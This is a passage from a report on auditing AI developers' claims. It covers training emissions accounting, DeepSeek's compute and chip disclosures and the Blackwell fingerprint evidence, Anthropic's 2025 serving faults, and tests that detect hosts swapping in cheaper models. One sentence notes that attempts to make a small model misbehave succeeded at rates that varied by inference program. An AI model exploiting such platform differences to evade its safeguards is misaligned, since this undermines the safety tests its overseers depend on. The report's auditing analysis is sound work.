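| High end, as printed | 760,000 kWh | 300 tonnes | 395 g per kWh |
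| Low end, if "2" is short for 200 | 570,000 kWh | 200 tonnes | 351 g per kWh |

As printed, the emissions range spans a factor of 150. The top of the energy range is only a third higher than the bottom, so nearly all of the difference would have to come from the carbon intensity of the electricity. An intensity of 3.5 g would need an almost entirely hydroelectric or nuclear supply, or an accounting method that credits clean power the company has paid for. An intensity of 395 g would suit a grid that burns a lot of gas and coal. If both were possible, AI21 either did not know where its model was trained or did not know how to account for the electricity's emissions.

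Its entry gives no explanation. The compute answers name two cloud companies but no region, and the carbon answer gives only the range. The researchers' comment beside it suggests a simpler possibility. They awarded the point because the first significant figure "could be any of 2 or 3", which makes sense only if they read the range as 200 to 300 tonnes.

AI21 probably meant 200 to 300 tonnes. The index's example answer uses 375 g per kWh for American data centres, and multiplying AI21's energy range by that figure gives 214 to 285 tonnes, which rounds to 200 to 300. AI21 may have applied an American average to its energy estimate and written the result in shorthand. Wan and colleagues repeat the range as "2 – 300" in their 2025 paper without comment, and a reader who takes it literally will believe the training run could have emitted less than a household does in a year.

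Naming the region and its grid's carbon intensity would have resolved this and let an auditor test the emissions claim. Location matters because the same energy would have produced about 30 to 40 tonnes on a largely nuclear grid at 50 g per kWh, and about 370 to 490 tonnes on a coal-heavy one at 650 g. For Jurassic-2, an auditor would need two locations and the share of energy used at each, because AI21 used two cloud companies. The TPUs were presumably in Google's data centres, since Google does not sell them as ordinary hardware, but the A100s could have been with either company.

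### Two ways of counting the same electricity

Even when the data centre's location is known, the emissions figure depends on the accounting method. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gives training emissions of 1,999 tonnes of CO₂e under the location-based method, which uses the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplied the data centre, and zero under the market-based method, which reflects the energy the company bought. The market-based figure is zero because Meta matches all its electricity use with purchases of clean and renewable energy.

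The 1,999 tonnes are roughly consistent with the rest of the card. Meta's H100s draw up to 700 watts each, so 7.38 million hours amount to about 5,200 megawatt-hours before overhead. The implied intensity is about 390 g per kWh, close to the American figure in the index's example. An outsider can do this calculation without knowing the site, but can't tell whether a cleaner or dirtier grid supplied the power. An auditor needs to know the site to check a location-based claim, and needs the power contracts and certificates to check a market-based one. Auditors can't test a brochure's claim of "zero-carbon AI" if no method is given.

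Mistral and Google each published an environmental study in the summer of 2025, but their figures are hard to compare. Mistral, working with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, estimated a footprint of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e for training its Large 2 model and 18 months of use, and 1.14 g for a 400-token answer from its chatbot. Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 g of CO₂e, excluding training.

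Mistral's emissions figure per answer is 38 times Google's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Mistral's is for a 400-token answer, while Google's is for a median prompt, which may get a shorter one, and the companies drew their boundaries differently. Google also used market-based accounting. Its 0.03 g, which includes a share for making the hardware, divided by 0.24 watt-hours comes to 125 g per kWh, a third of the 375 g in the index's example. At 375 g per kWh, the electricity alone would have emitted 0.09 g. Mistral published emissions, water and mineral use but no energy total, so nobody can do the same calculation for its model.

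Neither study would have earned its company a training point in the index, because Google's covers only inference and Mistral's covers an older model than the one the researchers scored, Medium 3. Wan and colleagues also object that a per-prompt figure is of limited use when most companies do not publish how many prompts they serve.

*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) argues that an open model can spawn large numbers of fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, and that developers rarely report these versions' energy use, water use and emissions in a comparable way. It proposes a shared format for reporting carbon and water across a model and all the versions derived from it, which would include small entries such as the triage vendor's week of fine-tuning.

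### Reasons for withholding, and replies

Anthropic withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying each time that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantage. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose information on 33 indicators. Google did so for 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons. On compute, Google argued that competitors could combine a FLOP total with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out its approach, and that malicious actors could use the same information to reverse-engineer parts of it.

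The commercial argument for withholding compute figures has some force. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and total FLOP can estimate the number of training tokens from the standard formula, so a rival could learn how Google balances model size against data. IBM and Writer disclosed everything on compute and are still in business, but they are weak counterexamples because, by their own accounts, they spent about $10 million or less on the models in question. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute, where a rival would have the most to learn.

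Companies also withhold facts that this argument doesn't cover. A rival would gain little from the name of a developer's cloud company, which OpenAI published in 2024 and then stopped publishing. The order of magnitude of a developer's compute would reveal less than the exact total. Google objects to publishing its FLOP total, but it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which the AI Office can request that total in confidence, so its objection does not rule out verification.

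Google says it does not disclose environmental figures because the industry has no standard method. The index accepts estimates if developers explain their method, so the lack of a standard does not prevent disclosure. But Google is right that simple estimates can mislead. The index's own example converts FLOP to energy at 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOP per megawatt-hour, using the A100's peak speed with sparsity. Applying that rate to AI21's 6 × 10²³ FLOP gives 160 megawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of the energy AI21 reported, so figures from developers using different methods may not be comparable.

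Security is the other common objection. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, earned the point for describing how they prevent theft of their models. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can describe their security in general terms with little or no harm to it. That does not necessarily apply to publishing a data centre's address, which would help an intruder far more than a general description of access controls.

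An auditor can check most claims with only the grid or the country. If a developer has one enormous cluster, even the grid may identify the building, but a site that large is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company. The developer could publish the country, the intensity it used and the accounting method, and show the address to an auditor who confirms that the three match.

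## DeepSeek: checking claims about compute, chips and location

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes more about its training runs than most of its rivals, and came third for compute disclosure in the 2025 transparency index. Many other developers publish nothing about their chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform.

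Critics doubted DeepSeek's figures, and American officials accused it of using chips that US law bars from China. Outsiders can test some claims on both sides with the numbers DeepSeek has published, but others depend on facts it has never published, such as how many chips it has and where they are.

### What DeepSeek reported for V3

DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. It stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the US restricted exports of the company's best chips in 2022. The two chips have the same peak speed for the arithmetic used in training, but H800s exchange data with each other more slowly.

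DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours of training. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of them, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 is the price of renting the chips for one run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, which can cost far more than the final run. IBM's final pre-training run for Granite 3 took a fifth of the model's budget, and at the same ratio V3 would have cost about $28 million. Outside estimates range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. A high estimate that includes costs DeepSeek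 left out does not contradict DeepSeek's figure.

### Two estimates of the compute

Dividing 2.788 million GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. Pre-training alone comes to 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. This agreement is weak evidence because the figures may not be independent. DeepSeek also reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours, the pre-training total. DeepSeek may have multiplied a measured rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours in the cluster's logs.

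The chip-based formula converts the hours into FLOP. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format. The chip's peak speed in that format is double its 16-bit peak, so the FLOP estimate depends as much on which peak is used as on the utilisation assumed.

| Utilisation | Using the 16-bit peak | Using the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

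All four results are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the largest is below it by less than 1%.

The other standard method narrows the range. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that total, the chips would have run at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak, and the result of 9.9 × 10²⁴ looks far too high. To reach the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times what it reported.

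*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check without relying on DeepSeek's token count. A common rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size. From this, the paper predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours. Its predicted cost, $2.9 million, was about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

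Doubts about V3 often start from a comparison with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but the difference in GPU-hours is what one would expect from the two designs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the Llama model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters for every token (all 405 billion, compared with V3's 37 billion), and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Meta's chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak.

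An outsider can download V3 to confirm its parameter count and measure its performance. Outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figures for tokens, chips and hours, though a large error in one would usually be inconsistent with the others. The claim that DeepSeek used H800s rather than H100s is harder to test because the two chips have the same peak speed. The best public evidence for it is that DeepSeek describes elaborate software for working around slow links between chips, which it would have needed less on H100s. The technical report describes the cluster but does not give its location.

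### What the Nature paper on R1 added

DeepSeek built R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on top of V3. The first version of its paper, in January 2025, gave no training cost. The peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in September, put the cost at $294,000 on 512 H800s, CTV News reported. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this figure appears in the supplement and excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Headlines that gave the model's cost as $294,000 therefore left out about 95% of the total training cost.

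According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, R1 trained for 80 hours. On 512 chips at V3's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $82,000 of the claimed $294,000. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, probably accounts for most of the difference. It trained for a further 198 hours on the same chips, according to the web article *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, a weaker source whose title misstates the total as $2 million. The two runs together would cost about $285,000, leaving $9,000 for smaller jobs such as preparing data.

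At $2 an hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total. Adding R1's training to V3's therefore leaves the model well below the EU threshold.

TechSpot reports that DeepSeek also acknowledged in the supplement, for the first time, that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them for early experiments with smaller models. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before US export restrictions on them took effect. Nvidia's confirmation is more useful than another statement from DeepSeek because Nvidia has its own delivery records. But Nvidia also has a reason to defend its sales, so an auditor would still ask to see those records.

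### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek probably had more chips than the 2,048 that trained V3, because it also needed chips for research and for answering users' requests. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek serves V3 and R1 on H800s.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800, and that about 10,000 of these were H100s. The firm did not publish purchase records to support its estimate. In April 2025 the China committee of the US House of Representatives accused DeepSeek of violating export rules, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The committee's figure of tens of thousands of restricted chips came from outside reports,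 not from an inspection.

The V3 figures could be accurate even if the estimate of 50,000 chips is right. That many chips could supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3 would have used less than 1% of them. The estimate is relevant to whether DeepSeek has disclosed all its large training runs. An auditor could check that only with compute accounting for the whole company.

DeepSeek has not given a total. It acknowledges using Nvidia chips but has not commented on whether export bans covered them, according to The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology* (2026). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, never money. The remark is consistent with DeepSeek having been short of chips, but it could equally explain why it would look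 for them elsewhere.

### V4 and the disputed chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, V4, in April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, gives the number of parameters and tokens for both. But its introduction does not break down GPU-hours and cost, as the V3 report did.

This omission matters more than it would have for V3. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. This estimate covers only pre-training. DeepSeek then trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and used them to teach the final model. V4-Pro could be above or below the threshold depending on how much of the specialists' training counts, and an outsider cannot tell which from the parameter and token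 counts.

Press reports disagree about whether DeepSeek disclosed which chips it used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. Huawei claimed only that its chips had done some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

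The technical report is little help in establishing which chips trained V4. DeepSeek tested one technique for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and reported the gains for inference, which shows only that the software can run on both. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a later project, in which a group including Huawei did further training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. A reader could easily mistake that for evidence about DeepSeek's original run.

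Huawei's share of the original run was probably small. Liang told investors to expect Huawei's first deliveries of training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, also guesses that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. DeepSeek did try to move training to Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a translation of Chinese reporting, attributes V4's delay partly to the work of moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend. DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be the first real test of training on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report of the plan, which was based on industry sources.

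#### The smuggling allegations

The other account of V4 involves Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which US rules bar from export to China. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. According to The Decoder's summary, the article's six sources said suppliers shipped the chips legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. They said dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but followed up reports of smuggling.

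In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. DeepSeek did not respond. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the circumstances. An auditor could use the official's statement as a reason to inspect the Inner Mongolia site, but could not base a conclusion on it.

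#### A fingerprint in the model files

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by Will DePue (formerly of OpenAI), published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its technical evidence came only from model files that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had released publicly.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking values generated from a number called a seed. A chip divides this work among its processing units, and the number of units determines where each value lands. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example: if 48 workers share the work, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training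 changes most of the values but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text. A researcher who finds the right seed and number of units can reproduce the unchanged values.

DePue recovered a seed for V3 and V4-Flash and reran the software on real chips. An H100 reproduced V3's surviving values, and a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows in V4-Flash bit for bit. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had named their chips.

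The result for V4-Pro is less certain. Its values match the layout of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, but an AMD chip with half its units switched off can produce the same layout. Unemployment Labs excluded that possibility for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the findings, but that the public code did not include the V4-Pro data and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from the companies in the coverage it reviewed.

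The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting values. DeepSeek could in principle have created them on one Blackwell and trained V4 on something else, though it had little reason to do so. The finding also does not resolve the older suspicion about V3, because H800s and H100s leave the same fingerprint.

### Where the chips were

Whether anyone broke the export rules depends largely on location. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese companies can remotely use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia may export Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* found no law against renting the chips there. The same V4 files could therefore have been produced on machines rented lawfully in Malaysia or on smuggled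 machines in Inner Mongolia.

The smuggling account fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro in one respect, the size of the servers. The Information's sources described servers with eight chips, which are easier to transport. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300, which match V4-Flash, in servers of that size, but it sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in racks of 72, which would be much harder to take apart and move unnoticed. This evidence is only circumstantial, because DeepSeek may have obtained chips by more than one route.

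### Where users' data went

The location of DeepSeek's user data was never in dispute. According to its privacy policy when its app became popular in January 2025, the company stored the personal information it collected on servers in China. The EU has not recognised Chinese data protection law as equivalent to its own, so a company that sends Europeans' data to China needs other safeguards.

Italy's data protection authority acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this wholly insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

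In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers into line with EU law, stop them, or withdraw its app in Germany. DeepSeek did not comply, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, leaving them to decide whether to remove it. She said DeepSeek had not provided convincing evidence that German users' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek's own policy named the country that held the data, so neither authority had to inspect a server to find out.

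The policy covered DeepSeek's own services. Anyone may download the models and run them elsewhere, so if the hospital's triage vendor used V3 through a European host, the nurses' notes would not have to go to DeepSeek.

### What an auditor could have settled

An auditor with full access to DeepSeek could have answered most of these questions from ordinary business records.

| Question | What outsiders can establish | Records that could settle it |
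|---|---|---|
| V3's training compute | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the token count is right | Job logs with the chips, hours and tokens used |
| H800s or H100s for V3 | Hopper generation | Chip serial numbers, Nvidia's delivery records |
| What V3 cost to develop | The rental price of the final run | Payroll, chip purchases, logs of trial runs |
| Total number of chips | More than one 2,048-chip cluster is likely | Asset register, rental contracts and electricity bills for every site |
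| Chips that trained V4 | Blackwell created V4-Flash's starting values | Job logs for the whole run, including any Huawei machines |
| Where V4 was trained | Unverified claims | Site visit, or hosting contract and remote-access logs |
| Where user data are stored | China, according to DeepSeek | Hosting contracts, server inventory, network logs |

V3's compute would have been the easiest claim to check. An auditor could total the hours in the job logs, compare them with the dates on the saved copies of the model, and confirm the number of tokens from the training software's counters. DeepSeek's total number of chips would be the hardest to check, since the company could leave a site out of its asset register or rent capacity through a company with another name. An auditor could therefore give a clear opinion on V3's training figures and still have to qualify any conclusion about DeepSeek's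 total compute.

For V4, invoices alone would not be enough, because if dealers moved servers through customs under false pretences, the paperwork at the Chinese end could still look regular. The auditor would need to read the serial numbers from the machines and ask Nvidia where it originally shipped them. If Nvidia had installed a server in Malaysia and the auditor found it in Inner Mongolia, that would be far stronger evidence for the smuggling allegation than any fingerprint in the model's files.

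## One model on several kinds of chip: Claude in 2025 and tests of hosted models

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips was mainly about training. Inference raises a different problem, because a provider can answer customers' requests on several kinds of chip. An auditor who tests the model on one kind may not learn how it behaves on another. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers reach it through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality on every chip, but in August and September 2025 some customers got worse answers than others. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three overlapping faults.

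### Three faults at once

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Faulty token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Wrong configuration | Compiler bug |
| Chips | Not stated | TPUs | TPUs |
| Route | Anthropic's API, and rarely Bedrock and Vertex AI | Anthropic's API only | Anthropic's API only |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
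| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Fix | From 4 September, complete by 18 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not stated | Not stated |

The misrouting began when Anthropic mistakenly sent a few ordinary requests to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August engineers changed how the company spread requests across its servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The routing was "sticky", so a customer whose first request reached a wrong server would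 probably return to it with the next one. Some customers were therefore affected much more than the average of 0.8% suggests.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer or obvious errors in code.

The faulty token search was harder to find. To write each token, Claude ranks the most probable candidates and picks one at random. On TPUs the ranking involves many chips, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for it. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

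Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the error in December 2024 with a patch for a different problem. That problem arose because the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps of the calculation from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. Two parts of the system could then pick different tokens as the most probable, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable one. In late August 2025 engineers fixed that mismatch and removed the patch, which exposed the error. They have since switched to an exact search, which is slightly slower.

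Anthropic's checks before a release included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. None of them caught the faults. The benchmark scores were noisy, and they barely moved because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read when users complained.

If an auditor had sent 500 test questions to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, about four would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had been wrong, the effect would not have stood out, because the score of a model that is right 90% of the time varies by about 1.3 percentage points between tests of that size by chance alone.

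Customers learned about the hardware late. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a status notice that listed models and dates and described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage", but did not mention chips. Anthropic published the full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, and linked to it from the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It also promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

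All of this is Anthropic's own description, and no outside auditor has confirmed it. The company also states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Customers cannot check that from the answers they receive, but an auditor with access to the server change logs could.

### Why the same parameters give different answers

Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model adds millions of terms for every token, and different chips and programs add them in different orders. The number of other customers' requests in the batch can also change the order, so the same chip may give a slightly different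 result at busy times.

Most of these differences are too small to change which token the model picks. But when two candidates are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and every later token builds on a different text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several commercial hosts and to their own copies of the same two models, with random sampling turned off. No host's answers ever matched theirs exactly. The probabilities also shifted slightly when the researchers switched from an H100 to an A100 or changed the software version.

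Quantisation deliberately rounds numbers, and the amount of rounding can depend on the chip. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model with the SGLang inference software, sets a lower-precision format by default on AMD chips for the memory that holds the model's intermediate results from the conversation so far. The guide describes this as giving up a little accuracy to save memory. A host that follows the instructions would serve the same model slightly differently on AMD and Nvidia chips, perhaps without intending to.

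Software can matter more than the chip. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models of up to 30 billion parameters with six inference programs, keeping the GPU, number format and prompts the same. The largest gap was on a set of school maths problems, where a small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, which is popular for running models on one's own machine.

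Most of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama discourages the model from repeating words, which is unsuitable for long calculations, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra start symbol to the prompt, and removing it added 7.4 points. Rounding had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. Switching off one way of reusing earlier calculations raised the score on a science test by seven questions out of 198 with Ollama and lowered it by one with another program.

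The researchers repeated the experiment on a different Nvidia GPU, the L40, and found much the same spread. This makes the inference program and its settings at least as important for an auditor to record as the model of GPU. But both chips came from Nvidia and the programs handled one request at a time, so the experiment cannot show that GPUs and TPUs give matching results under a real load. Two of Anthropic's three faults occurred only on TPUs.

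### Harmless variation and changes that matter

Variation between platforms is harmless if it is no larger than the variation between repeated runs on one platform and does not shift the results in a particular direction. An auditor who treated every difference as a fault would fail every host. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a converted version of a later Moonshot model, is a plausible example of harmless variation. Its makers changed the number format of most of the parameters and claim that all four benchmark scores stayed within two standard errors of the published ones, a gap that chance could explain. Moonshot had already released the original in a 4-bit format, so "4-bit" on a host's website is not evidence of reduced quality in this case. It is more useful to compare the host's format with the one the developer released.

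Two platforms can get the same score on a test and still give different answers. In the maths test, Ollama and the reference program gave different final answers to 27% of the problems, well above the gap in their scores. Pape and colleagues found the same pattern in many other pairs of programs. Two platforms could each assign the right priority to 92% of a hospital's patients but make mistakes on different patients. An auditor could still report the average accuracy, but not that a patient would get the same priority on either platform.

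Safety results also vary with the inference program. The share of attempts that got the small DeepSeek model to misbehave varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. A provider that tests its model's refusals on one set of servers therefore has weaker evidence about its other servers than it may think.

### Testing hosts from the outside

Anyone may download an open-weight model, so an auditor can run a copy and compare a host's answers with it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers. They sent the same 25 prompts to the host and to their own reference copy, about ten times each, and compared the completions position by position:

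distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

S is the average number of positions at which two completions have the same token. If the host runs the same model as the reference, its answers resemble the reference answers as closely as those resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the researchers calculated it many times for samples they knew came from the same source. When they altered models themselves, for example by quantising them, the test detected the change in a median of 77% of cases.

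In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, since both are ordinary practice, so an endpoint failed only if it matched neither. Perplexity failed for every model. Its version of the smallest one was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

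Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could change their outputs. One of them, Together AI, said it quantised models, and it still passed every test. Liang co-founded Together. The paper declares this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication. An assurance firm with the same connection would have had to let someone else do the work.

A failed test does not show the cause, or whether the answers were worse. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the difference in accuracy. The results are more than two years old and do not show what these companies serve now.

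#### Hosts that cheat part of the time

A dishonest host could answer some requests with a cheaper model and the rest with the advertised one. Cai and colleagues found that Gao's test did no better than chance when the host used a quantised version for only 20% of requests. Other methods did worse than Gao's test. Classifiers trained to tell quantised models' text from the originals' were right about half the time, and benchmark scores hardly differed between the two. On a broad knowledge test, one of the larger Llama models scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% in an 8-bit format. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model.

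*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that is harder for a host to recognise. The auditor sends each prompt only once, as an ordinary customer would, and compares the answer with many answers from a local copy of the model.

Honest hosts complicate all these tests because they choose their own settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 endpoints that each served one of two open models and showed no sign of cheating. When calibrated to tolerate the normal range of settings, neither Gao's test nor the rank-based test could detect within 200 requests a host that replaced 10% of short answers.

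Their own method uses the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is. It corrects for settings that shift all the scores together, such as a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. It then counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. It wrongly flagged each honest host in at most 7% of audits. Each audit cost less than 16 US cents in API fees, plus a few minutes on a GPU.

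The method had two important gaps. With long answers, it caught at most 7% of cases where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, even if the host replaced a quarter of the answers. It also rarely flagged hosts that ran the model in a 4-bit format, partly by design, since the researchers counted some 4-bit versions as legitimate. It flagged these hosts in about 1% of audits or fewer with short answers. With long answers, it never flagged the 4-bit hosts of one model but flagged some of the other model's in about a third of audits.

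*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) took a different approach and similarly found that whether an auditor could detect a change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers depended on the model and the questions. A clean result from one of these tests is therefore not very reassuring to a hospital worried that its host has quantised the model. It would be simpler to ask the host which number format it uses.

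These tests also need a trustworthy reference, and outsiders cannot download Claude or GPT to make one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead builds a fingerprint for each model from a reference endpoint and compares it with the answers from a relay, a company that passes customers' requests on to the developer or claims to. An auditor can use such a method to check a reseller against Anthropic, but not to check Anthropic itself, because Anthropic's own endpoint is the reference.

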